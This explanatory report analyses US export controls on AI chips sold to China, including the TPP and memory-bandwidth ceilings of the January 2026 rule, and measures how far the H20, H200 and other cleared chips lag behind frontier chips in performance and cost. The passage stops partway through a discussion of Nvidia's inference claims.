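# How far export-controlled AI chips lag behind the frontier, and how quickly they become obsolete

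## How do US export rules decide which AI chips may be sold to China?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and administers export controls, sets numerical limits on chip performance. Anyone who wants to ship a chip above those limits to a Chinese buyer needs a government licence. American companies have continued to sell chips in China, but older or weaker ones than they sold at home. The main seller has been Nvidia, which designs most of the world's leading AI chips. People disagree about how wide the gap is, how quickly older chips stop being useful, and what a fixed limit achieves while chips keep improving. Much of the disagreement stems from what the limits measure and what they leave out.

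### What an AI chip does

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. A neural network stores what it has learned as billions of numbers, called weights, in large tables (matrices). Running the network consists almost entirely of multiplying these matrices by numbers that represent the input. An accelerator can do many thousands of these multiplications at once, far more than a laptop's processor, but it does few other tasks well.

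Training sets a model's weights. Computers run text or images through the network, measure how far its output is from the right answer, adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this over trillions of words. Training a leading model is a single job that can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Inference is the use of the finished model, in which the model answers a question one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It consists of many small jobs, each of which may need only a handful of chips.

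Manufacturers advertise processing speed, measured in arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s). It sets an upper limit on how fast a chip can train a model, but other limits often slow the chip further. The 2026 rules were written around Nvidia's H200, a Hopper-generation chip that began shipping in 2024. It can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and read 4,800 gigabytes a second (GB/s) from its memory. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 gigabytes. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read every weight once and do about two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition, or about 140 billion operations in total. The arithmetic units could do this about 14,000 times a second, but the memory can deliver the weights only about 69 times a second. The user therefore gets about 69 tokens a second, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99%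 of the time.

That is why memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory, counts as a separate property. Leading AI chips get it from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor. Bandwidth limits performance less, and processing speed matters more, when operators handle many users' requests together, because the chip then reads the weights once for all of them. The same is true when a model processes a long prompt, which it can do in one pass, and in training, where each reading of the weights serves thousands of tokens.

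The speed of the links between chips also limits performance. The largest models do not fit in one chip's memory, and chips training a model together must constantly exchange intermediate results. Nvidia connects eight H200s in a server with links that carry 900 GB/s per chip, counting both directions. Such a group, in which the chips can work almost as one, is called a scale-up domain. In Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, a domain can hold 72 chips. Traffic between domains runs over a much slower network. A chip with slow links may therefore be as good as any other for a small inference job but a poor choice for a large training run, although its advertised speed is the same in both cases.

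### Turning speed into a legal number

A chip's processing speed depends on the format of the numbers it handles. FP16 numbers have 16 bits, FP8 numbers have 8 and FP4 numbers have 4. Halving the number of bits reduces precision but usually about doubles the operations per second. A limit on operations per second that didn't adjust for bit length would therefore depend on which format the regulator picked, and would go out of date when engineers learned to train models in a shorter one.

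BIS gets round this by multiplying. Its measure, total processing performance (TPP), is

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation,

taken at whichever format gives the highest product. (The regulation counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one step and then doubles the count, which comes to the same thing.) For the H200 the two main formats agree:

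- at FP16, 989.5 × 16 = 15,832
- at FP8, 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Nvidia's brochures often give figures twice as large as these because they usually assume "sparsity", which lets the chip skip half the multiplications when the weights contain zeros in a suitable pattern. TPP is calculated from the speed without sparsity. Multiplying speed by bit length gives the same result for each number format here, but this isn't true of every chip. On Nvidia's B300, a later Blackwell chip, the 4-bit rate is about three times the 8-bit rate instead of twice, so the 4-bit product is larger and determines the chip's TPP.

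TPP does not account for memory or the links between chips, so a designer could halve a chip's memory bandwidth or cut its link bandwidth to a tenth without changing its TPP.

Performance density, a companion measure, relates speed to the size of the silicon:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres.

The applicable area is the area of the logic circuits made with three-dimensional transistors, in practice those of the 16-nanometre generation and later. The H200's processor measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. A chip with a high density does a lot of computing on little silicon, and making one takes an advanced factory. Even if such a chip is small and has a modest TPP, it may still be a good building block for a large cluster.

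Analysts who want to compare whole fleets usually convert them into H100-equivalents, after the Hopper chip that Nvidia brought out in 2022. The H100 has the same arithmetic units as the H200 and so the same TPP, and the conversion is

H100-equivalents = number of chips × TPP of each ÷ 15,832.

Some analysts use 8-bit or 16-bit speed instead of TPP, which makes no difference for Hopper chips. The H100-equivalent is a convenient unit, but like the measures it is based on, it leaves out factors such as memory speed. An H200 counts as exactly one H100, although its memory is more than 40% faster, which lets it produce text faster.

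### Licences, and the limits of 2022 and 2023

A chip that requires a licence can still be sold if BIS approves the exporter's application after consulting other agencies. The likelihood of approval depends on the review policy BIS applies. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant shows why the sale should be an exception, which few do in practice. Under case-by-case review, BIS weighs each application on its facts, with no declared presumption. Moving a chip from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review can open a market worth billions of dollars, even though the exporter still needs a licence.

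An export-eligible chip is one that the rules allow into China, whether or not it needs a licence. A licensed chip is one that needed a licence and got it. Until 2025, Nvidia's business in China relied on chips that needed no licence because it had designed them to stay within the limits.

In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to sell a chip to China if its speed multiplied by bit length came to 4,800 or more and its links to other chips could carry 600 GB/s or more. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, just met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 GB/s. Because the rule covered only chips that met both, a company could avoid the licence requirement by slowing the links alone. Nvidia did this with the A800 and the H800, and the H800 kept the H100's full speed in the low-precision formats that AI uses.

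A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the 2022 limits. BIS dropped the test of link speed, so that a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself, and brought in performance density to catch smaller chips. Without a density test, a buyer could have assembled a powerful cluster from many small chips, each of them below 4,800. For chips meant for data centres the result was a grid:

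| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needed for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | a licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | a licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | advance notice to BIS, which could then demand a licence |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | advance notice to BIS, which could then demand a licence |

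At the same time, BIS tightened the controls on chipmaking machinery in a separate rule. It extended the licence requirements, which already covered China and Macau, to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The machinery controls affect what China can make for itself, and therefore how much an American chip is worth there.

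The 2023 grid closed the gap that the H800 had used, but it did not restrict memory. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, which puts it just outside every row of the grid. Its memory is faster than the H100's. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth. This made memory bandwidth part of the test, though at first only through notices to individual companies.

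### The rule of January 2026

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote this into its export rules five weeks later. Its press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), lists the H200, AMD's MI325X "and similar chips" as eligible for case-by-case review.

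The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, defines "similar" by two ceilings. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. Chips at or above either number stay under the presumption of denial. The licence requirement still begins at the 2023 threshold of 4,800 TPP. The new TPP ceiling, more than four times higher, helps determine which of the chips that need a licence have a real prospect of getting one.

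BIS does not explain how it chose the limits of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 GB/s for memory bandwidth, but it seems to have chosen two products, the H200 and the MI325X, and set the limits to admit the faster one. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, so both limits are about a third higher than its figures. The MI325X is much closer to the limits. Its 8-bit speed of about 2,615 trillion operations a second gives a TPP of 20,919, less than half a percent under the limit, and its memory bandwidth is 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's B200, the first big Blackwell chip, exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and memory bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s.

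The ceilings cover only two of the properties that decide how useful a chip is. BIS sets no maximum for the speed of the chip's links, the capacity of its built-in memory or its peak power draw, though applicants must report all three and an independent laboratory must check most of the figures. Link speed was one of the two criteria in the 2022 test, but in 2026 it is only a reporting requirement.

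An application to export a chip under both ceilings gets case-by-case review only if the exporter also files a certification covering supply, volume, customers and testing, or commits to file it before export. Otherwise, the presumption of denial applies.

Under the volume condition, the exporter must show that the total TPP of a given chip sent to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of the total TPP of the same chip shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The count runs from the day the chip first shipped to American customers until the day of the application. Since every unit of one product has the same TPP, this amounts to counting chips. If American customers had received one million H200s by the date of an application, China's allowance would be 500,000 in total, not per year. A chip that has sold well in the United States for two years therefore starts with a large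 allowance, which stops growing when American buyers move on to newer generations. Each product has its own cap, so US sales of Blackwell chips don't increase the number of H200s that may go to China.

The applicant certifies that the exports will not delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It also certifies that the Chinese order will not use factory capacity that would otherwise make comparable or better chips for American users. The second promise is hard to test from outside. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes Hopper and Blackwell chips on closely related production lines, and while those lines are full, almost any new H200 takes the place of another chip. Chips already in a warehouse need no new capacity. BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of what applicants certify, but does not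 say how it would check the promise about capacity.

The customer conditions bar military and intelligence users, weapons programmes and companies on US blacklists from receiving the chips or using them remotely. The buyer must describe how it screens its own clients. If it rents out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users who are located, or whose parent company is based, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. A cloud provider may not give the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. This last condition goes well beyond hardware sales, and compliance depends largely on what Chinese companies choose to report.

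As the last step before export, a laboratory headquartered in the United States with no financial stake in the deal must confirm that the chips perform at or below the figures in the application. The laboratory may choose a sample from each batch to test. The tests must take place in the United States, and the case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States; shipments from any other country remain under the presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China must first enter the United States, where they incur a 25% import tariff, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports. The tariff took effect alongside the licensing change and uses the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). An import tariff is easier to collect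 than a charge on exports because the US Constitution forbids export taxes.

The more lenient policy applies to buyers located in China and Macau. A Chinese company can therefore apply under it to buy H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, but still faces the presumption of denial if the data centre is in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not explain the difference. It does say that the conditions are generally meant to keep China from ending up with more advanced computing power than the United States has or can supply. Although that aim is relative, the two ceilings are fixed numbers, and only the volume cap changes with the American market.

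### Can a newer chip qualify?

According to its opening summary, the January rule covers the H200, its equivalents and lesser chips, provided that they "are commercially available in the United States at the time of publication". The trade lawyers at Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg read this as a requirement, telling clients in *BIS Eases Rules on Exports of Chips to China* that a chip must have been on sale in the United States on 15 January 2026 to qualify. If they are right, this condition matters more than any other for the age of the chips China can buy, because no later product can qualify and the eligible chips will fall further behind what American buyers can get each year.

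The binding text, however, contains no cut-off date. The amended paragraph of the regulations, § 742.6(b)(10)(iii), grants case-by-case review to "commodities" below the two ceilings if the exporter supplies the required information. None of the nine accompanying certifications mentions a cut-off date either. American courts treat the codified regulation as the law and use the explanatory text printed before it to help interpret unclear passages, but the absence of a date does not make this passage unclear.

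The text implies that an exporter must have sold a chip in the United States, in quantity, before applying to export it, though those sales need not predate January 2026. This is because the volume cap is half of American sales of the same chip. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, therefore has no allowance under the case-by-case policy. A cut-down version of an existing chip would probably have none either, since the regulation identifies a product by its specifications and the new version would start with no American sales of its own.

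On this reading, Nvidia or AMD could release a new chip in 2027 that stays just under the ceilings of 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s, sell it to American customers first and then apply to export it. The chip could have more memory, faster links and much lower power use than an H200, because the rule limits none of these. It is doubtful that Americans would buy such a chip, given that the B200 already far exceeds both ceilings, but an inference chip that trades raw speed for low cost is plausible.

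The summary is still partly right, because BIS has discretion. Nobody has a right to a licence under case-by-case review, and officials who regard January 2026 as the cut-off can refuse a licence for a newer chip without citing a rule. An exporter would have little chance of challenging a refusal in court, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises the controls, exempts BIS's decisions from most of the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. It is safest to describe the performance ceiling as law and the cut-off date as a statement of intent. Newer chips can in principle become eligible, but only if they are no faster than those of 2024 on the two measures that BIS limits.

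### Whether the policy still applies

Case-by-case review appears to remain the policy in early December 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule issued in November, chiefly restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad once that use passes 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100-equivalents. The rule also amends § 742.6, which contains the January policy, but BIS describes those changes as adding a licence requirement for five countries at risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, and removing a worldwide requirement left over from the Biden administration. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) lists four main changes, none of which withdraws the January policy. AsiaOne's 18 November report that Nvidia had stopped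 its licensed shipments to China also describes the January easing and mentions no repeal.

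## How far behind the frontier has each chip cleared for China been?

Nvidia has designed four leading AI chips for China since the controls of October 2022: the A800, the H800, the H20 and the B30A. The first three went on sale there, but the US government refused to allow sales of the fourth. In the winter of 2025–26, the government cleared two chips that had been on general sale in the United States, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Estimates of how far each chip trailed the best American chip of its day vary widely, partly because people measure the gap differently.

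### Three measures of lag

The simplest way to measure a chip's lag is to count the generations between it and the newest chip on sale. Nvidia's recent generations are Ampere (2020, starting with the A100), Hopper (2022), Blackwell (around the start of 2025) and Rubin (2026). But performance can vary widely within a generation. The H200 has 6.7 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20, though both are Hopper chips.

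A performance ratio is the best American chip's figure for a given property divided by the allowed chip's figure. If the ratio is 3, a buyer needs, on paper, three allowed chips to match one of the best American chips on that property. The most important ratios here are those for TPP and memory bandwidth, the two properties that the January 2026 rule limits.

The time lag is the time since the release of the first Nvidia or AMD chip that was at least as fast as the chip being compared. A chip that equals the current leader has no lag. Like the ratio, the time lag can differ between processing and memory.

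The H20 shows how much these measures can differ for the same chip. When it appeared in November 2023, it belonged to Nvidia's current generation. Its memory was faster than the H100's, but it had less than a sixth of the H100's TPP, a level Nvidia had first passed three and a half years earlier.

### The A800 and H800

A month after the October 2022 export rule, Nvidia disclosed the A800, an A100 whose links to other chips carried 400 GB/s instead of 600. It had the same arithmetic units and memory as the A100 and needed no export licence.

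The best American chip by then was the H100, which was just reaching customers. It had 3.2 times the A800's TPP and about 1.6 times its memory bandwidth. The A800 was an A100, a chip from 2020, with slower links between chips. The A100 trailed the H100 by the same amounts in TPP and memory bandwidth, so most of the A800's disadvantage came from its age rather than from Nvidia's cut to the links.

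By contrast, the H800, which followed in March 2023, had no lag by any of the three measures. It was an H100 with links of 400 GB/s instead of 900, and Nvidia changed little else that affected AI work. Its TPP of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second (TB/s) matched the H100's, and no better chip was on sale in the United States. The slower links mattered in large training runs, but neither TPP nor memory bandwidth captures that. Chinese companies could buy the H800 without a licence for about seven months, until the rule of October 2023.

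### The H20

Nvidia replaced the H800 with the H20 within weeks. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reported on 9 November that samples already existed and mass production would begin within a month.

The new rule limited processing power but not memory or link speed, so Nvidia cut only processing power. Tom's Hardware lists the H20 at 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. The H100's TPP is 6.7 times as high. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory at 4.0 TB/s, against the H100's 80 gigabytes at 3.35 TB/s. It also has the H100's full link speed of 900 GB/s, more than twice that of the H800.

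Nvidia did not publish how it had slowed the H20, but the figures give a good idea. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* found 78 active processor blocks in a benchmark entry, against 132 in the fastest H100. The H20 performs 44 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second, about two-thirds of the H100's speed, which roughly fits the number of blocks. But losing 41% of the blocks would not reduce TPP by 85%. The speed of the matrix units determines TPP, so Nvidia must also have slowed these units in the remaining blocks, to around a quarter of their normal rate.

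The cut had little effect on generating text for one user, the task that depends most on memory. The H20 can read the weights of a 70-gigabyte model about 57 times a second, compared with about 48 for the H100. That makes the H20 19% faster on paper, close to the "over 20%" advantage in running language models that Patel and colleagues gave. In this idealised calculation, the H20 can serve about 37 users together before its arithmetic units become the bottleneck, compared with nearly 300 for the H100.

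The time lag in processing is also imprecise, because the leading chip improves in jumps. The first Nvidia chip to pass the H20's TPP was the A100 in May 2020, which gives a lag of three and a half years as of November 2023. But the A100 was more than twice as fast as the H20. Nvidia's previous leading chip, the V100 of 2017, had a TPP of 2,000, only 16% less than the H20's. If performance had grown at a steady rate between the V100 and the A100, it would have passed the H20's level around the end of 2017, and the lag would have been about six years.

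The H20 sold well at first. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) puts Nvidia's 2024 sales of it at $12–15 billion. In July 2025, three months after requiring a licence for the H20, the US government said it would grant licences after all, for both the H20 and AMD's MI308. By then Nvidia was selling its Blackwell chips, including the B200, which has a TPP of 40,000 and memory bandwidth of 8 TB/s in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, where it runs slightly faster than in ordinary servers. The H20 had not changed since November 2023, but the frontier chip's advantage in processing performance had grown from 6.7 times to 17 times. The H20 had also gone from having more memory bandwidth than the frontier chip to having half as much.

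The second clearance had little commercial effect. Washington demanded 15% of the revenue for the licences, and Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the chip. In August 2025, Nvidia ordered its suppliers to stop making it, according to Becher's timeline in *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*.

### The refused B30A

Nvidia was already working on a successor, the B30A, which was to be a Blackwell chip with one compute die (the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic) instead of the B300's two. Tom's Hardware, citing an August 2025 Reuters report, said it would have about half the B300's computing performance and half its memory. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) projected four stacks of memory instead of eight, which would also halve the bandwidth. Nvidia did not confirm any of this, but the reported design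 implies a TPP of about 30,000 and bandwidth of about 4 TB/s.

The B30A would have had half the processing, memory and bandwidth of a B300, a very different cut from the one Nvidia made to the H20. Nvidia was expected to charge about half as much for it, so two B30As would have matched one B300 on all three measures for about the same price. The B30A also had the B300's support for 4-bit arithmetic, which no Hopper chip has. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, called it more than 12 times as powerful as the H20 and put it at more than 18 times the export threshold. The Institute was using 1,600 TPP, the lowest level at which a dense chip needed a licence. The B30A would have been at about six times the main threshold of 4,800.

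When the Trump administration decided against the sale in November 2025, the B30A had half the processing performance and bandwidth of the B300. It was about one year behind in processing and two in bandwidth, because bandwidth had grown more slowly. American chips had first passed a TPP of 30,000 with the B200, about a year earlier, and 4 TB/s with the MI300X, which AMD released in December 2023 with 5.3 TB/s.

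### The H200 and the MI325X

A month after refusing the B30A, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200. It was the best Hopper chip, and the version cleared for China was the same one American customers had been buying since 2024.

The H200 has about half the B30A's TPP, but McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that it has 20% more memory bandwidth. The US government had therefore allowed the H200 while refusing a chip that was newer and had more processing power but less bandwidth. McGuire calls the H200 the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for China. That is right if "approved" means licensed, but the H800, which needed no licence in 2023, had exactly the same TPP, though weaker memory and links.

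Comparing the H200 with the B300, the best American chip in December 2025, requires choosing between two published figures for the B300's 4-bit speed. Nvidia's specifications come to 13,500 trillion operations a second per chip in an eight-chip server and 15,000 in the liquid-cooled, 72-chip GB300 rack. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists both, so both are correct, for different versions of the product. The comparisons here use 15,000 because the rack was the fastest version an American customer could buy.

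| Comparison | B300 in a GB300 rack | H200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 3.8 |
| 8-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 5,000 | 1,979 | 2.5 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 8.0 | 4.8 | 1.7 |

With the server version, the TPP ratio would be 3.4 and the 8-bit ratio 2.3.

The TPP ratio is larger than the 8-bit ratio because of the B300's unusual 4-bit speed, which makes its TPP 1.5 times what its 8-bit speed would give. Another factor of two comes from having two compute dies where the H200 has one. What remains is an improvement of about 26% per die at 8 bits:

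3.8 ≈ 2 (dies) × 1.26 (8-bit speed per die) × 1.5 (extra 4-bit speed)

The B300's memory is 1.7 times as fast as the H200's because it has eight stacks instead of six and each stack is 25% faster. Most of the advance from Hopper to Blackwell therefore came from putting more silicon in each package and using a shorter number format. The manufacturing process changed little, since both generations use versions of TSMC's 4-nanometre technology.

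The extra 4-bit speed should count only if someone uses it. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, a second report from the Institute for Progress, Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025) compared the chips mainly at 8 bits. They argued that leading AI companies used that format more, even on Blackwell, and that nobody was yet known to have trained a large model in a way that benefited from the 4-bit speed. They expected some companies to start doing so in 2026. For December 2025, 2.5 times was therefore probably a fairer estimate of the processing gap for training than the 3.8 times given by the legal measure. The bandwidth gap is 1.7 times in either format.

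AMD's MI325X has attracted far less attention than the H200, although its TPP is 32% higher and its memory bandwidth 25% higher. The B300 had 2.9 times the MI325X's TPP and 1.9 times its 8-bit performance, but only 1.3 times its bandwidth. AMD had already released the MI325X's successor, the MI355X, which has nearly twice the TPP.

### The gap once Rubin shipped

These figures went out of date within the year. Nvidia's specifications for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, list 35,000 trillion operations a second per chip at 4 bits and 17,500 trillion at 8 bits, both of which give a TPP of 140,000. The more widely advertised figure of 50,000 trillion operations a second assumes sparsity, which TPP excludes. The specified memory bandwidth is 19.2 TB/s, below the 22 TB/s that Tom's Hardware reported when Nvidia launched the chip in January 2026.

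Nvidia's Rubin is the best American chip on sale in early December 2026, but it is not yet the typical one in an American data centre. Nvidia began shipping Rubin systems around the end of August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. They brought in $20 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October (Shilov 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), under a fifth of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia announced for the quarter. On 1 December Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice-president, put shipments at more than 1,000 racks a month, which 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, converts to about 72,000 chips.

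The H200 is two generations behind Rubin, which has 8.8 times its processing power and 4 times its bandwidth. Both gaps have more than doubled since Trump announced the H200's clearance. Comparing the chips at 8 bits no longer narrows the processing gap, which remains 8.8 times because Rubin is only twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8. The gap falls to about 4 times only at 16 bits, an older and slower format.

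The table below shows how far each chip was behind the frontier on the date of the decision to allow it, or on its launch date if it needed no licence. The last row shows the H200 again in December 2026. Each gap is the best American chip's figure divided by the allowed chip's, and time lags are rounded to the nearest half-year.

| Chip | Date and status | Best US chip then | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Generations behind | Processing gap | Bandwidth gap | Time lag, processing | Time lag, bandwidth |
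|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Nov 2022, no licence needed | H100 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 1 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.5 years | 2 years |
| H800 | Mar 2023, no licence needed | H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | none | none |
| H20 | Nov 2023, no licence needed | H100 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 0 | 6.7 | 0.8 (ahead) | 3.5 years | none |
| H20 | Jul 2025, licences promised | B200 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 1 | 17 | 2.0 | 5 years | 1.5 years |
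| B30A (reported design) | Nov 2025, refused | B300 | about 30,000 | about 4.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1 year | 2 years |
| H200 | Dec 2025, cleared | B300 | 15,832 | 4.8 | 1 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 3 years | 2 years |
| MI325X | Jan 2026, cleared | B300 | 20,919 | 6.0 | 1 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 2 years | 1 year |
| H200 | Dec 2026, still eligible | Rubin | 15,832 | 4.8 | 2 | 8.8 | 4.0 | 4 years | 3 years |

The MI325X counts as one generation behind because AMD's MI355X had replaced it. No row has a larger bandwidth gap than processing gap, so anyone who judges these chips by TPP alone will tend to overestimate how far behind they are at generating text.

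### How officials described the gap

US officials have usually described these chips by rank or age, and seldom by how much slower they are. In July 2025, after the government reversed its position on the H20, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that China was getting only Nvidia's "fourth best chip", as Becher recounts.

Lutnick's description of the H20 as the fourth-best chip is right by memory bandwidth, if one counts the B300, which was then just reaching its first customers. The B300 and B200 tied for first, the H200 came third and the H20 fourth, ahead of the H100. By processing speed, the H20 came sixth among these chips, behind the B300, B200, H200, H100 and the A100 of 2020. Lutnick may have been counting product lines. A rank also doesn't show the size of a gap. The H20 had half the memory bandwidth of the best chip and was 17 times slower at processing.

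In August 2025 Trump called the H20 "obsolete", according to Brookings. That is defensible for training large models, because the H20's processing performance was that of a chip older than the A100, and the B300 was about to widen the gap to 25 times. But the H20's memory was not obsolete. Its bandwidth was still higher than that of the H100, which American companies were using in large numbers, and the US government had restricted the H20 four months earlier partly because of that bandwidth.

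That same month, the Institute for Progress reports, Trump said he might allow a weakened Blackwell chip with "30% to 50%" taken off. That would have left a processing gap of only 1.4 to 2 times, smaller than for any chip on sale in China since the H800. The weakened chip would also have had 12 to 17 times the processing power of the H20, which Trump was calling obsolete.

Trump ruled out Blackwell sales in November on the stated grounds that no other country should have the most advanced chips. The decision to clear the H200 a month later was consistent with that, since the Blackwell B300 was from a newer generation and had more processing power and bandwidth.

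## How much of the gap shows up in real training and inference?

When President Trump cleared the H200 for sale to China in December 2025, a B300 could do 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations a second as an H200. But AI companies buy chips by the thousand, and H200s are cheaper, so a Chinese company can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. For work that divides easily among many chips, the per-chip ratio exaggerates the disadvantage. Price-performance, the useful computing a buyer gets per dollar, is a better guide.

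For other work, the ratio understates the gap. Some models run best on dozens of chips joined in one scale-up domain, but an H200 server joins only eight. Some developers use 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200's hardware does not support. Buying more H200s does not fully solve either problem.

### The cost of an equally powerful training cluster

In a December 2025 report for the Institute for Progress, Khan and colleagues estimated that a cluster of H200s would cost about 50% more than a cluster of B300s with the same total 8-bit speed. An eight-chip B300 server performs 36,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and an H200 server 16,000 trillion, so matching one B300 server takes 2.25 H200 servers. They used median rental prices, $41.24 an hour for the B300 server and $22.58 for the H200 server, as a stand-in for purchase prices. Based on data from 41 clusters that had trained frontier models,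 they assumed that servers make up 71% of the B300 cluster's cost, the network between them 19% and electricity 10%.

If the B300 cluster costs 100, these inputs give the following bill for the H200 cluster:

| Item | B300 cluster | Multiplier | H200 cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71 | 2.25 × 22.58 ÷ 41.24 = 1.23 | 87 |
| Network | 19 | 2.25 | 43 |
| Electricity | 10 | 2.25 × 10.2 kW ÷ 15.1 kW = 1.52 | 15 |
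| Total | 100 | | 145 |

More than half of the additional cost is for the network, because 2.25 times as many chips need 2.25 times as many cables and switch ports. Khan and colleagues put the premium for the refused B30A at 20% because two B30As would have cost about as much as one B300 but needed twice the network.

This effect grows with the age of the chip. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, needs no licence for export to China, and a V100 server rents for less than a tenth of the price of a B300 server. But on the same inputs, a cluster of V100s working at 16 bits would cost about ten times as much as the B300 cluster, with the network accounting for two-thirds of that.

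The H200 does much worse if a developer can do all the training arithmetic in 4 bits. The B300 server's speed then triples, and matching it takes 6.75 H200 servers. Those servers cost about 4.4 times as much as the B300 server, so the H200 has 23% of the B300's price-performance, close to the 20% in the report. If the developer could do only half of the work in 4 bits, a matching H200 cluster would cost about 2.2 times as much as the B300 server.

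The estimate is rough, and some of its simplifications favour the H200. It assumes that both clusters reach the same share of their theoretical speed. But matching 100,000 B300s takes 225,000 H200s, and industry experts told Khan and colleagues that slow links may start to hold back training on clusters of well over 100,000 chips. The estimate also predates the 25% US tariff on chips bound for China. If the tariff raised the price of the whole server by 25%, the H200 cluster would cost 67% more than the B300 cluster instead of 45% more.

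### Is 4-bit training common yet?

By December 2025, Khan and colleagues had found only partial moves towards 4-bit training. Nvidia had trained an experimental model in its 4-bit format with little loss of quality, but it had only 12 billion weights. OpenAI used 4-bit numbers for its open GPT-OSS models but mixed them with longer ones, so the chips had to do the arithmetic at 8-bit speed. Google and Anthropic relied on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which did not support 4-bit training.

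There were some signs of change. Nvidia announced later that month that it was training the larger models of its Nemotron 3 family in 4 bits, though it has an interest in showing that its format works. *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Continues To Set World Records for MoE Pre-Training* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported record training speeds for Blackwell racks in July 2026, but benchmark records do not show which format AI companies choose for their own models. Earlier formats took three to four years to spread, according to an Epoch AI analysis that Khan and colleagues cite. On that schedule, the 4-bit format, which arrived with Blackwell around the start of 2025, would become standard in 2028 or 2029.

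Four-bit training was probably still the exception in 2026, so the cost gap between an H200 cluster and a B300 cluster was closer to 1.5x than to 4.4x.

### Taking apart Nvidia's 30-fold claim

The gap in inference is harder to measure because it depends on how fast each user gets an answer. Processing more requests together gets more total tokens out of a chip, but each user waits longer for the next one. A chipmaker can advertise results for whichever number of requests suits it. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives an example from the November results of MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group. With 1,536 requests at once, a Rubin system produced 48,929 tokens a second, or 32 for each user. With five requests, the same type of system gave each user 161 tokens a second but produced only 804 in total.

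In March 2024 Nvidia claimed that its GB200 would have 30 times the inference performance of an H200, chip for chip. The GB200 is a Blackwell chip for 72-chip racks. Nvidia's test used a large mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its weights among many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Khan and colleagues accepted the figure for that test but argued that little of it would remain for a buyer comparing costs:

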